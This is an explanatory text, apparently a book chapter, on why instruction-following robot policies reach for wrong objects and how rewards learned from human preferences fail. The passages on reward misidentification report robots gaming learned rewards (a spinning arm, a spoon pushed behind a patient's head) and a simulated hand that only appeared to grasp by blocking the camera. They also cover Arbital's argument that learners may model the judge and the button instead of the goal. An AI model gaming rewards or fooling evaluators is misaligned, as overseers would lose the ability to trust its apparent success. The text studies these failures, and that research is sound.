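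## How robots that follow instructions reach for the wrong object

A written instruction should remove some of the ambiguity in demonstrations. If a visitor tells the guide robot "take me to the roses", the robot no longer has to work out from the gardener's steering whether roses or tulips matter. But the instruction is also another input from which a policy can learn a shortcut. In experiments with simulated robot arms, the request had no effect on some policies. Others responded to it but still went to the wrong object, in one case even though activity inside the network tracked the right one.

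### From an instruction to a movement

A VLA is built on a *vision-language model*, a network that is trained on images and text and can, for example, answer questions about a photograph. Further training on robot demonstrations teaches it to output movements. *From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two common designs. Some VLAs, such as OpenVLA, divide movements into discrete units and produce them one at a time, as a language model produces words. Others, such as π0, add a second network that specialises in actions.

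π0.5, the successor to π0, matters most in this section. It receives pictures from a fixed main camera and from a camera on the arm's wrist, together with the instruction. The network divides each picture into 256 patches and represents each patch by a *token*, a list of numbers. The pieces of the instruction become tokens too, and so do the actions that the network is about to produce. Through the attention weights, a patch that shows a packet of butter can take in information from the word "butter", and the action tokens can draw on both.

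To produce a movement, π0.5 starts with random numbers in place of the next ten actions and improves them in ten small steps. Each step computes

*A*′ = *A* + δ·*v*,

where *A* is the current draft of the ten actions, *A*′ is the next draft and δ is one tenth. The network predicts *v*, the direction in which to change the draft, from the images and the instruction. (Researchers call *v* a velocity, but it is not the speed of the arm.) The robot carries out the first five actions, takes new pictures and starts again. The random numbers don't depend on the instruction, so the instruction can influence the arm only through *v*.

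*Visual grounding* means locating a named object in an image. Vision-language models can do this, and robot builders expect vision-language-action models to inherit the ability. If a policy uses grounding to choose where the arm goes, the arm's destination changes when the butter is moved. But a policy could instead learn to associate "butter" with a particular spot on the table. In LIBERO-Object, a set of ten simulated tasks in which an arm puts groceries into a basket, each requested item has one fixed place in its demonstrations, so both rules produce the same movements in the demonstrations.

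### Moving the object or changing the request

*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) alters the LIBERO tasks so that the two rules lead to different actions. Its Position test moves objects but keeps the instruction. In the grocery tasks, for example, the requested item swaps places with another. Its Task test changes the instruction and keeps the scene. LIBERO-Plus, a separate collection of altered LIBERO tasks, includes a Layout test that rearranges the scene.

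In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran six VLAs on all three tests. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which each model completed the task. The Position and Task columns are averages over three groups of tasks. Most figures for the original tasks come from the models' developers.

| Model | Original tasks | Position | Task | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.8 | 9.4 | 9.7 | 72.6 |
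| SmolVLA | 87.3 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 60.0 |
| TurboVLA | 97.7 | 5.8 | 8.7 | 73.2 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 11.2 | 27.3 | 74.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 24.7 | 76.9 |
| π0.5 | 96.7 | 31.7 | 29.6 | 85.8 |

According to *LIBERO-PRO*, scores above 90% on the original tasks largely reflect rote memorisation rather than comprehension of the instructions. The grocery tasks seem to support this strongly. After the swap, five of the six models completed at most 0.6% of them, and π0.5 completed 16.6%. The drop was much smaller in the Layout results, though, so the effect depends heavily on how the objects move. A swap is particularly hard because another item is exactly where the requested one was.

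Low success rates also overstate how often the arm picks the wrong object. In six of the twenty Position tasks outside the grocery group, none of the methods that Zhang and colleagues compared ever succeeded. Yet in five of those six, π0.5 went to the right object in 60% to 100% of episodes, so something else about the altered tasks evidently made it fail. Zhang and colleagues therefore also recorded where the gripper first closed, and counted a *reach* when it closed on the requested object.

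### Remembered scenes and remembered places

On the five grocery tasks where the gripper's first close gave a clear result, the five weaker models closed at the requested item's old place in 796 of 800 episodes after the swap, and never on the item itself. π0.5 closed at the old place in 121 of 200 episodes and on the moved item in 42.

This still doesn't show what made the arm go back. Suppose the guide robot learned two tours. In the spring layout, visitors always asked for the tulips, which stood by the pond. In the summer layout, they always asked for the roses, which stood by the gate. One day, with the spring layout in place, a visitor asks for the roses, which are in pots along the wall. A robot that learned to choose its route from the layout drives to the pond. One that learned a fixed place for the word "roses" drives to the gate. Only a robot that locates the roses in its camera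 image drives to the wall.

Zhang and colleagues set up the same three-way choice with groceries. They gave the arm a familiar scene but an instruction from a different training task. They chose scenes where the requested item was not where it had been during training.

| Model | Episodes | Place of the scene's usual task | Requested item's old place | Requested item | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
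| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

The first three models mostly took what the paper calls the *scene shortcut*, in which the arm did what it usually did in that scene, whatever the instruction. The policies that reached for a Coke can when told to move a spoon behaved similarly. The three π models mostly took the *instruction shortcut*, in which the arm responded to the instruction but went to a place learned in training rather than to the object in the picture. All three would have passed a test that checked only whether the arm changed course when the instruction changed.

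### Attention on the right object, the arm at the wrong place

A robot that returns to an old location may have lost the ability to find the named object, or it may still have that ability but move its arm based on something else. Zhang and colleagues looked for traces of grounding by measuring how much attention weight the tokens of an object's name placed on each patch of the main camera's image.

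The researchers first did this for PaliGemma, the vision-language model that all three π models are built on. When they moved a wine bottle, the weights for its name moved to the bottle's new position. Among the π models, only π0.5 showed a similar shift, and the share of the weights on the moved bottle rose from 0% to 30%. Over nine objects, the patches showing the moved object received on average 6.4 times as much weight as the average patch. They received only 1.3 times as much when the researchers substituted another object's name, so the effect was specific to the right word. In the four other models for which the paper reports this measure, the figure for the right name was between 0.8 and 1.5.

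The three π models had all trained on the same LIBERO demonstrations, but the difference between them was already present after their earlier, more general robot training, before they had trained on any LIBERO task.

In π0.5, the weights followed the object, but the arm usually went back to the old place. The paper is named for this mismatch. To find out whether the information behind those weights affected the movement, the researchers had to change the network's connections and watch the arm.

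### Cutting the routes from the words to the arm

Information from the instruction can reach π0.5's action tokens in two ways. On the *grounding pathway*, image tokens first take in the instruction, and the action tokens then draw on those image tokens. On the *direct pathway*, the action tokens draw on the instruction without going through the image. Zhang and colleagues tested each route as follows:

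1. They swapped the requested grocery item with another and kept the instruction.
2. For the *grounding cut*, they forced every attention weight from the image tokens to the instruction to zero, in all layers and at every step of producing the movement. The image tokens then contained nothing about the request.
3. For the *direct cut*, they did the same to the weights from the action tokens to the instruction. The request could now reach the arm only through the image.
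4. They ran 200 episodes under each condition, with the same starting arrangements, and recorded where the gripper first closed.

They also checked that each cut worked as intended. Under the grounding cut, shuffling the instruction's words left the image tokens unchanged. Under the direct cut, replacing the instruction's contents left the actions unchanged as long as the image tokens stayed the same.

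| Connections cut | Reached the moved item | Closed at its old place | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Grounding pathway | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct pathway | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

After the grounding cut, the arm never reached for the object, so information about the object's new position had been guiding it in the successful episodes. The direct cut more than doubled the number of reaches, so the direct pathway had been steering the arm away from the object in many of the failed episodes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that π0.5 uses its grounding, but the instruction shortcut often overrides it.

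The table uses a strict count of reaches. In two of the five tasks, the swap happened to put the requested item where another task's item had stood in training. An arm that reached for it there might only have been repeating a movement learned for that other task, so the researchers left those episodes out of the count. This is why the direct cut produced more completed tasks than reaches. With those episodes included, reaches rise from 43 to 104 of 200.

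The shortcut was hard to detect in the unaltered scenes. With the direct pathway cut, the arm still reached the right item in 199 of 200 episodes. In a larger repeat with the grounding pathway cut instead, it did so in 213 of 250. Either pathway was usually enough by itself when the object was in its familiar place, so training had done little to favor one over the other.

A further experiment isolated the direct pathway from the instruction to the action tokens. In scenes where the original request was for orange juice, the researchers withheld the instruction from the image tokens and gave the action tokens an instruction for a second item. In all 50 trials, the gripper first closed where that second item had been during training. It did so in 30 trials when the action tokens received no instruction either. The instruction had therefore supplied a location without help from the image.

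The direct pathway is only part of the explanation. The gripper still closed at the old place in 61 episodes with that pathway cut, and in 86 with both pathways cut. In the second case, no information about the request could reach the actions, so the scene itself or some default movement must also have drawn the arm there. π0.5 seems to have a weaker version of the scene shortcut as well as its instruction shortcut.

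### Strengthening one effect and removing the other

The cuts also suggested a correction. *Pathway-Separated Guidance* (PSG) computes *v* three times at every step: once normally, once with the object names hidden from the main camera's image tokens (*v* without names), and once with the whole instruction hidden from the action tokens (*v* without direct words). The differences measure what each route contributes:

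*v*ᵍ = *v* − (*v* without names),

*v*ᵈ = *v* − (*v* without direct words).

PSG then replaces *v* with

*v*′ = *v* + *a*·*v*ᵍ − *b*·*v*ᵈ.

Zhang and colleagues set *a* to 5 and *b* to 1, which amplifies the grounding effect and removes the direct effect. The method changes only the arm's motion, not the gripper's opening and closing. It needs no retraining and does not have to be given the object's position.

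In an invented one-dimensional example, positive numbers point towards the moved object and negative numbers towards its old place. The normal prediction is −2, the prediction without names is −3 and the prediction without direct words is +1. Then *v*ᵍ is 1 and *v*ᵈ is −3, and PSG gives −2 + 5·1 − 1·(−3) = 6, so the arm moves towards the object instead of its old place.

Earlier methods compared the normal prediction with one made without any instruction and amplified the whole difference. If the two effects in the example add up, the prediction without an instruction is 0. Adding the difference once more gives −4, which sends the arm to the old place even faster. Something like this happened with CAG, one such method. On the alphabet soup task, it cut reaches for the soup from 21 to 5 out of 50, and most of the gripper's first closes were on the butter, which was now in the soup's old place.

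Across all ten grocery tasks after the swap, PSG raised the share of episodes in which π0.5 reached the target from 22.0% to 52.6%. Task completion rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. The largest gain was with the moved milk, which π0.5 reached in none of 50 episodes without PSG and in 46 with it. Success on the original tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%, and each round of computation took about 50% longer.

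These headline figures slightly overstate the method's benefit, because the researchers chose *a* and *b* on tasks and starting positions that overlapped with the evaluation. Even on the episodes that shared neither, reaches rose from 18.2% to 42.5% and successes from 13.9% to 28.2%, though most of these episodes still ended in failure.

Even on the full set, 296 of the 500 episodes failed with PSG. In 237 of them, the gripper first closed somewhere other than on the target, and 199 of those involved four items: ketchup, barbecue sauce, salad dressing and tomato sauce. In the other 59, the arm reached the item but did not complete the task. Orange juice accounted for 43 of these.

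The barbecue sauce shows one reason why PSG fails. Its name drew no more attention to the bottle than other items' names did, and its grounding effect had no reliable direction, so PSG had nothing useful to amplify. The same limit appears across models. On π0, whose attention weights didn't follow moved objects, PSG increased the number of reaches from 0 to 6 in 500 episodes.

The robot also missed more often when objects had moved farther. In a separate test, the researchers moved three objects and left their old places empty. π0.5 reached every target that had moved less than 20 cm, but only 24% of those that had moved more than 30 cm. PSG raised that 24% to 50%, and an artificial push in exactly the right direction raised it to 81%. Even with that push, the arm completed only 18% of the tasks. On a wider range of grocery items moved more than 30 cm, the arm with PSG reached the target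 in only 17 of 246 episodes.

The models without good name attention also reached some targets that had moved a short distance. π0 reached 42.5% of the targets that had moved less than 20 cm, and none that had moved farther. This may be because the cameras help the arm adjust its movement once an object is near the gripper. That would correct a small error at the end of a reach without changing where the arm was initially heading.

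The PSG results do show that some of π0.5's failures did not come from missing skills. With PSG, the same network completed more than twice as many of the altered grocery tasks, with none of its learned parameters changed. *LIBERO-PRO* therefore draws too sharp a contrast between memorisation and comprehension for π0.5, which shows some of both. Its verdict of memorisation still looks about right for π0 and the models that followed the scene.

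### An orange instead of orange juice

A word in the instruction can also lead the arm to a wrong object that is present in the scene. Fang and colleagues tested several policies on 50 simulated tasks, including one with the instruction to put a carton of orange juice on a plate. They then added an orange to the scene. They ran each version of the task 72 times per model, over 24 arrangements of the objects.

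The first pair of columns in the table gives the percentage of episodes in which the gripper came within 5 cm of the juice. The second pair gives the percentage in which the robot moved another object it was not supposed to pick up. There are two versions of π0 because the researchers fine-tuned the released model and also trained a version without the released model's earlier robot data.

| Model | Near the juice, no orange | Near the juice, with orange | Moved a wrong object, no orange | Moved a wrong object, with orange |
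|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, fine-tuned | 87.5 | 1.4 | 0 | 77.8 |
| π0, without earlier robot data | 65.3 | 12.5 | 0 | 73.6 |
| SpatialVLA | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50.0 |
| Magma | 100 | 25.0 | 0 | 50.0 |

Most of these are probably *wrong-object failures*, in which a robot performs the requested action on a different object and fails the requested task. The measure also counts objects that the arm merely knocks, but accidental knocks can't explain why the arm so rarely approached the juice. Success rates also fell, from 12.5–30.6% without the orange to at most 8.3% with it.

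Other distractors did far less harm. When the researchers added irrelevant objects to a scene with a carrot, all four models still approached the carrot in at least 94% of episodes and moved a wrong object in fewer than 3%. Results were even better with a Coke can, although the fine-tuning data contained no cans. Clutter lowered the rate at which the fine-tuned π0 put the carrot on the plate from 36% to 22%, but SpatialVLA's rate rose from 12.5% to 21%.

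Wrong-object errors returned when a distractor was related to the wording of the instruction. The researchers replaced the word "carrot" with a description of it as a rabbit's favourite vegetable, and put a toy rabbit in the scene. The fine-tuned π0 then moved the wrong object in 51% of episodes, compared with at most 3% when the description or ordinary distractors were used alone. The other version of π0 did so in 18%, SpatialVLA in 4% and Magma never. Before any robot training, PaliGemma could tell that the description meant the carrot when asked about the same scene in words.

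Telling the robot not to use the irrelevant object helped little with the orange. The fine-tuned π0 moved a wrong object as often as before, and SpatialVLA did so slightly more often. Only Magma improved substantially, from 50% to 21%. Describing the juice indirectly instead of naming it did not solve the problem either. Across two versions of that test, the four models moved a wrong object in 42% to 83% of episodes, so a literal match between the word "orange" and the fruit may not fully explain the errors.

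Fang and colleagues conclude that associations in language override visual grounding. That is plausible, but they did not examine the networks' internal pathways, and it is equally possible that the fruit was the best match for the request under visual grounding. They also did not test the juice beside an equally bright object with an unrelated name, such as an apple, to separate the effect of the word from that of the fruit's appearance. Appearance alone is an unlikely explanation, however, because there were almost no wrong moves toward the clutter around the carrot and the can.

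A guide robot with the same weakness might ignore butterflies on every ordinary tour but follow one when a visitor asks for the butterfly bush. A robot with the instruction shortcut can go wrong even without a distracting object, because the word "roses" is enough to send it to last year's rose bed, whatever its camera shows. Clearing the garden of distractions would not prevent this second error.

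## How rewards learned from people's choices and reactions go wrong

People can teach a robot by demonstrating or giving instructions before it acts, or by judging what it has done, which is often easier. A visitor who could never steer the guide robot through the garden can watch recordings of two tours and say which was better. A program can fit a reward model to many such choices, and the robot can then train on the model's scores. But a reward model can predict people's choices almost perfectly and still give its highest scores to behaviour that nobody would choose. Some designers instead reward a robot for live reactions, such as a handshake or an attentive face, but those signals have other weaknesses.

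### From a choice to a score

A well-known version of the method comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues' *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Four things happen in a loop:

1. The robot acts, and the program cuts the recording into clips of one or two seconds.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, calls them equal, or says that they can't be compared.
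3. The program adjusts the reward model to fit all the choices so far.
4. Reinforcement learning changes the policy to raise the total score that the model gives it.

The third step needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Write *R*(A) for the sum of the scores that the model gives to each moment of clip A. The *Bradley-Terry formula*, which dates from 1952, gives the probability that a person prefers clip B to clip A as

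P(B over A) = exp *R*(B) / (exp *R*(A) + exp *R*(B)).

This equals 1/(1 + exp(*R*(A) − *R*(B))), so only the difference between the two scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of one half.

Suppose the guide robot's reward model gives 0.5 points for each second beside the visitor and 0.6 points for each butterfly in view. In clip A, which lasts ten seconds, the robot spends 8 seconds beside the visitor and no butterflies appear, so *R*(A) is 4. In clip B, it spends 6 seconds beside her but three butterflies appear, so *R*(B) is 3 + 1.8 = 4.8. The formula predicts that people will choose B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 69%.

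The program then compares this prediction with the person's actual choice. Its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to that choice. The penalty is 0.37 if she picked B and 1.17 if she picked A, in which case the program would raise the points for company and lower the points for butterflies.

The score can end up rewarding butterflies because people enjoy them, or because they come out in weather that makes tours go well anyway. It may be impossible to tell which from people's choices alone. While no clip has more than three butterflies, the mistake does little harm, since the best clip is still one in which the robot stays with the visitor throughout (5 + 1.8 = 6.8 points). But a robot that trains on this score may find a flowering bush with twelve butterflies and get 7.2 points for parking in front of it with no visitor at all.

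Among several changes to the basic method, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. The predicted 69% then becomes 0.9 × 69% + 5%, or about 67%, and no prediction can exceed 95%.

With 700 human choices, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks, although the program had no access to the true reward. For a four-legged robot called Ant, human choices worked significantly better than choices generated from the true reward. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot was "standing upright", and this apparently guided the learning. So when people respond to something beyond the formal objective, their choices can help the robot learn as well as mislead it.

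### Accurate predictions and failed tasks

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, used three simulated tasks to examine when the method fails. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth. In Itch Scratching, the robot has to scratch a particular spot on a person's arm.

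All three tasks come with a predefined reward, which the researchers treated as the true one. For Reacher, it is the negative of the distance to the target, minus a penalty for large joint movements. The researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward, then recorded it with anywhere from none to all of its actions replaced by random ones, so the recordings varied widely in quality. A program, rather than people, then compared pairs of recordings and labelled the one with the higher true reward as preferred. The largest dataset contained every pair among 324 recordings, or 324 × 323 / 2 = 52,326 comparisons.

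The researchers fitted a reward model to these labels, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Task | Test accuracy of the reward model | Learned score: policy trained on learned / true reward | Success: policy trained on learned / true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | 10.0% / 82.7% |
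| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | 60.3% / 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | 1.3% / 97.0% |

Test accuracy is the share of comparisons between new recordings that the model judged correctly, and all three models did well on it. The middle column shows that in every task, the unsuccessful policy earned a higher learned score than the successful one. The learned reward itself therefore favoured the wrong behaviour, so the failures can't be explained by reinforcement learning not finding the behaviour with the best score. Tien and colleagues use the term *reward misidentification* for this combination of low error on test comparisons and poor behaviour once a policy optimises the learned reward.

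Even the 60.3% for Feeding overstates how well the policy did. Its average true reward was −27, compared with 129 for the policy trained on the true reward.

In Reacher, where a robot arm has to reach a target, the arm learned to fold up and spin very fast. The reward model had correctly scored recordings of an ordinary folded arm below recordings of successful reaches. But in the training data, states with a high reward also had slightly higher joint speeds, so the model had learned to give a small bonus for speed. The spinning arm moved far faster than anything in the recordings, which made the bonus large enough to outweigh the loss from missing the target.

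Christiano and colleagues had also included Reacher among their eight tasks, and their method nearly matched training on the true reward there with 700 choices. Tien and colleagues used 52,326 comparisons and did worse, for reasons that are not obvious. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting choices about the robot's latest behaviour, so a spinning arm would soon have appeared in the clips being compared. In their main experiment, Tien and colleagues collected all their comparisons beforehand. The two set-ups also differed in clip length, in the inputs and in how they fitted the model. The failures in the table therefore show that this method can go wrong, but not how often it does in practice.

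### How the spoon ended up behind the head

In the feeding task, let *y* be the spoon's position relative to the mouth, in centimetres, along a line from front to back, with negative values in front of the face and positive values behind the mouth. The true reward includes a deduction for distance, which is −|*y*| along this line. The reward model learned something closer to *y*, the signed difference.

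The correct and learned scores are identical as long as the spoon is in front of the face. If one spoon stops 5 cm short of the mouth and another stops 15 cm short, both scores put the first ahead by 10 points, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives the same probability for each score. No number of comparisons in this region could tell the two scores apart. But if the spoon goes 20 cm past the mouth, the correct score is −20 and the learned score is +20, which is higher than the learned score for a spoon that stops at the mouth.

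Most of the recordings approached the mouth from the front, and low-reward states were far more common there than on the other side. The reward model therefore had little evidence that the score should start to fall once the spoon had passed the mouth. The robot duly moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it. (A real patient would presumably have stopped this early, which is one reason to run such tests in simulation.)

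The spoon's position relative to the mouth is highly relevant to the task. The model relied on this quantity but combined it with the others in the wrong way, so removing irrelevant objects, such as a butterfly, from the scene would not have helped. In Itch Scratching, the robot made the same mistake with signed distance. It also learned a bonus for moving two of its joints, so it turned the last section of its arm in circles while keeping the tip near the itch.

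### Irrelevant inputs, noisy choices and missing information

Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions to see what affected the quality of the learned rewards. In Reacher, the true reward doesn't depend directly on the joint angles or joint speeds. Removing these and the other nuisance features from the reward model's input greatly improved the arm's performance, which fell almost in proportion to the number of such features left in. Test accuracy changed only slightly, so an engineer who checked only that would hardly have noticed the difference. In Feeding, removing nuisance features brought no benefit, because the main error involved a relevant feature, the spoon's position.

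The researchers also simulated four kinds of imperfect judge:

- One chose at random according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities instead of always picking the better recording.
- One gave less weight to the earlier part of each recording.
- One skipped pairs in which both recordings were bad.
- One picked the wrong recording 10% of the time.

Performance fell sharply while test accuracy stayed high. The first and third judges led to far worse policies than a perfect judge did, although test accuracy was at least as good. The first judge mislabelled fewer than 3% of the pairs, so even a small share of errors can do damage. Adding more comparisons from this judge seemed to make the policy even worse, although the proportion of errors stayed about the same. The reward model was fitted without the allowance for random answers that Christiano and colleagues used, which might have softened the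 effect.

The judge who skipped pairs made no mistakes. But by skipping pairs in which both tours were bad, as a busy visitor might, this judge left out comparisons from which a model could learn which kinds of bad behaviour are worst. A policy in training may stray into those kinds.

Missing information had the largest effect of all. When the researchers hid the food from the reward model, the robot still brought the spoon close to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded in only 4.0% of attempts. With the food visible to the reward model, the figure was 97.3%. (That is much higher than the 60.3% in the main comparison, so results on this task evidently vary a good deal with the set-up.)

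The arm didn't need information about the food to feed somebody, since a policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99.0% of attempts without it. But the reward model needed that information to learn why one recording was better than another. Without it, the model gave too much weight to the spoon's position, and to a joint angle and two components of the arm's movement that had no bearing on the true reward. Designers choosing a reward model's inputs therefore have to consider what people care about as well as what the robot needs in order to move.

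Several plausible remedies did not work reliably. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 5.7% to 60.3% in Feeding, but only from 4.0% to 10.0% in Reacher and from zero to 1.3% in Itch Scratching. Larger reward models did not reliably help either. In one test of two models, the larger was closer to the true reward on the recordings used to train it (a distance of 0.210 against 0.233) but further from it in the states the robot went on to visit (0.707 against 0.598). A penalty for straying from the recorded behaviour made the results worse, because the penalty was itself a learned score that the robot found ways to exploit.

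A natural remedy is to keep asking people for comparisons during training, so that they see the strange behaviour as soon as it appears. Tien and colleagues recommend this, and it may explain why the earlier Reacher experiment succeeded. In their own preliminary test, they ran 50 rounds, each time adding comparisons involving ten recordings of the latest policy and then training the reward model and the policy a little further. The reward model's test error was very low, but the policy still performed poorly. They don't establish whether a longer or better-designed version would have worked.

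### Did the person mean the object or its appearance?

The judges in those experiments, apart from the deliberately flawed ones, always knew which recording was better, but people see only what the camera shows them. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the work by Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

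Training can produce such policies without any plan to deceive, although OpenAI describes them as tricking the evaluators. If people approve of clips in which the hand seems to hold the object, the reward model learns to give those clips high scores. The policy then learns by trial and error to produce them in the easiest way, and hovering in front of the camera is easier than grasping the object.

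The labels were wrong in this case, and the model may have predicted them very well. The feeding error was nearly the reverse, since the model there extended correct labels wrongly to situations that the recordings hardly covered. More choices from the same camera would only have confirmed the mistake. The white lines worked because they changed what people could see, and a second camera would probably have done the same.

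Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an article from a reference site that covers AI alignment, treats this as a general difficulty in telling a machine what one means. Suppose somebody wants a machine to put a strawberry on a pedestal. One person places various objects there, and a second person presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry. The machine learns from the button. But each press comes at the end of a chain of causes:

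strawberry on the pedestal → the person sees it → she takes it for a strawberry → she presses the button.

The person wants to indicate the strawberry, but she can only do so by pressing a button. A realistic plastic strawberry would also get her to press it, and a small robot could run over and press it itself. All the training examples may fit "strawberry", "thing that looks like a strawberry" and "whatever gets the button pressed" equally well.

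Arbital further argues that for a sufficiently capable learner, the later links fit the labels better. If the person once slips on a banana peel and presses the button while a scarf is on the pedestal, a theory of what causes button presses can explain that label, but a theory about strawberries can't. The same goes for any regular mistake, such as being fooled by plastic fruit. Training a learner only for predictive accuracy therefore favors modeling the person and her mistakes along with the fruit.

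This depends on a learner that models the judge well enough to predict her errors, and on training that rewards the extra accuracy. Neither condition held to any great extent in the experiments with robot arms. Engineers also routinely prevent models from fitting every odd label, because a model that fits accidental errors usually predicts worse on new data. Systematic errors are harder to dismiss because they recur in new data. The robot hand shows that even a simple learner can exploit a systematic error without any model of the person.

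The Arbital article considers three remedies. The machine could stay close to the examples, for instance by buying the same strawberries from the same supermarket. It could ask people which of the possible meanings they intended. Or its designers could restrict the concepts it learns, so that "strawberry" may refer to simple properties of the fruit but not to the psychology of whoever is looking at it. The article raises doubts about the second and third. The machine would have to ask in words or detailed descriptions, because actually testing a plastic strawberry on the judge would just produce another button press. And a rule against modelling the judge might fail if the machine's concept of the fruit became so complicated that it contained a model of her anyway. These doubts concern very capable future systems. The article reports no experiments, though it suggests a toy one with a judge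 who makes regular mistakes.

If visitors rate the guide robot's tours using footage from a single camera at the gate, the robot may appear to be walking beside someone when it is trailing five metres behind. Footage from the side would show the gap.

### Giving the robot the features that people use

A person comparing two clips judges them by certain features, but the reward model is fitted to her choice using whatever features it has. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* that many failures in robot learning come from a mismatch between the person's features and the robot's. They define a *representation* as the internal description of a situation that a person or robot uses for a task. They think engineers should work directly on making the robot's representation resemble the person's, rather than hoping that this happens as a by-product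 of learning the task.

They ask four things of a good representation. It should capture everything relevant to the task and leave out what is irrelevant. People should be able to teach it with little effort, and it should be open to inspection. To measure how well a robot's representation φ_R matches a person's representation φ_H, they propose

ψ = −min_F Σ ‖*F*ᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − λ·dim(φ_R).

The sum runs over all situations. *F* is a linear map, so it can only rescale and combine the robot's features. The first term measures how closely the best such map can reconstruct the person's features from the robot's. The second applies a penalty of λ for every feature the robot uses, which discourages keeping irrelevant ones.

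Suppose the patient cares about the spoon's distance |*y*| from the mouth, but the robot represents only the signed difference *y*. At the positions −2, −1 and 0, which are in front of the mouth or at it, multiplying *y* by *F* = −1 gives |*y*| exactly, so the error is zero. When the positions 1 and 2 are added, the best linear map becomes *F* = 0, and the squared error is 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10. Data recorded only at the first three positions would therefore hide the poor overall match. If the robot represented |*y*| directly, the error would be zero everywhere with the same number of features.

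The formula is hard to use in practice because it requires knowing every situation, including those that nobody has recorded, and the person's own representation, which nobody can observe directly. People could supply labels for the representation, but that takes effort. After reviewing more than 100 papers, Bobu and colleagues conclude that more structured representations give better alignment but always require more human work.

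In the itch-scratching experiment, a movement counted as a scratch only if the tool touched the right area, had moved far enough since the last contact and didn't press too hard. Tien and colleagues gave the reward model all the measurements it needed to identify a scratch, but it never learned to do so, even with more data, a larger network and no nuisance features. Performance rose dramatically when they added an input that indicated whether a scratch had occurred. That input nearly gave away the answer, so the result shows more about the value of the right feature than about how to find it.

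The hidden food shows the risk of removing too many features. If an engineer kept only the features that seemed important and forgot about the food, the representation would be simpler, but the robot would spill the food.

### Handshakes, gaze and engagement as rewards

Comparing clips takes time that visitors to a garden would rather spend looking at the flowers. Many *social robots*, which are robots designed to interact with people, therefore learn from feedback that arises during the interaction. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2021) surveys robots that learn from deliberate praise and criticism, and others that learn from touch, facial expressions, or estimates of engagement and comfort. Deliberate feedback is biased toward praise, and people give less of it as they get bored or tired. Natural reactions need no extra effort from the user, but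 they change slowly, which can delay learning.

A simple example is a robot trained to shake hands. In *Robot gains Social Intelligence through Multimodal Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues (2016) put a humanoid robot called Pepper in cafeterias, common rooms and a department reception for about four hours a day over 14 days. It could wait, look towards a person, wave, or offer its hand. When it offered its hand, it earned 1 point if a touch sensor under a woollen glove on its right hand registered a touch, and lost 0.1 if not. The other three actions earned 0.

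The sensor detects contact with the glove. It doesn't measure whether the person was pleased to meet the robot, and a shopping bag brushing against the glove might well have counted too. Still, the signal seems to have served its purpose. Volunteers who reviewed the trained network's decisions in new scenes approved of 95.3% of them. The network chose not to offer a hand to people who were working on a laptop, carrying things or taking the robot's picture. Qureshi and colleagues infer that it had learned to recognise what people were doing. That may be right, but the examples don't show which features it used, and it could have made the same choices by detecting only that people's hands were occupied.

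The size of the penalty changed the robot's manners. With no penalty for a failed handshake, the robot always tried for one, and with a penalty of 1 it became reluctant to try at all. A short calculation explains why. If *p* is the chance that the person responds and *c* is the penalty, the average immediate reward for offering a hand is *p* − *c*·(1 − *p*). This beats the zero for waiting when

*p* > *c*/(1 + *c*).

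With a penalty of 0.1, a 9% chance of success is enough to make an attempt worthwhile. The threshold rises to 17% for a penalty of 0.2, 33% for 0.5 and 50% for 1. This calculation leaves out later rewards, such as a handshake that follows a successful wave. Of the five penalties the researchers tried, including zero, 0.1 produced the decisions the volunteers liked best. The touch sensor could not have shown which penalty to use, so the researchers needed human judgement to set it.

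In Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues' follow-up, *Show, Attend and Interact* (2017), the robot also turned towards the part of the image with the largest attention weight. Attention weights alone don't usually show what a machine will do, but here the designers used them to steer the robot's head and body. In public, 74% of this robot's handshake attempts succeeded, compared with 48% for the earlier version. The researchers still considered the rate low. One reason was that the robot kept offering its hand to people who had already shaken it.

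The repeated handshake offers are more like the spilled food example than the butterfly one, because the robot lacked information that mattered. It had no lasting record of whom it had already greeted. The researchers planned to add one. They also show a failure labelled "Attention error", but the label doesn't establish what drew the robot's attention or whether the reward had taught it to look there.

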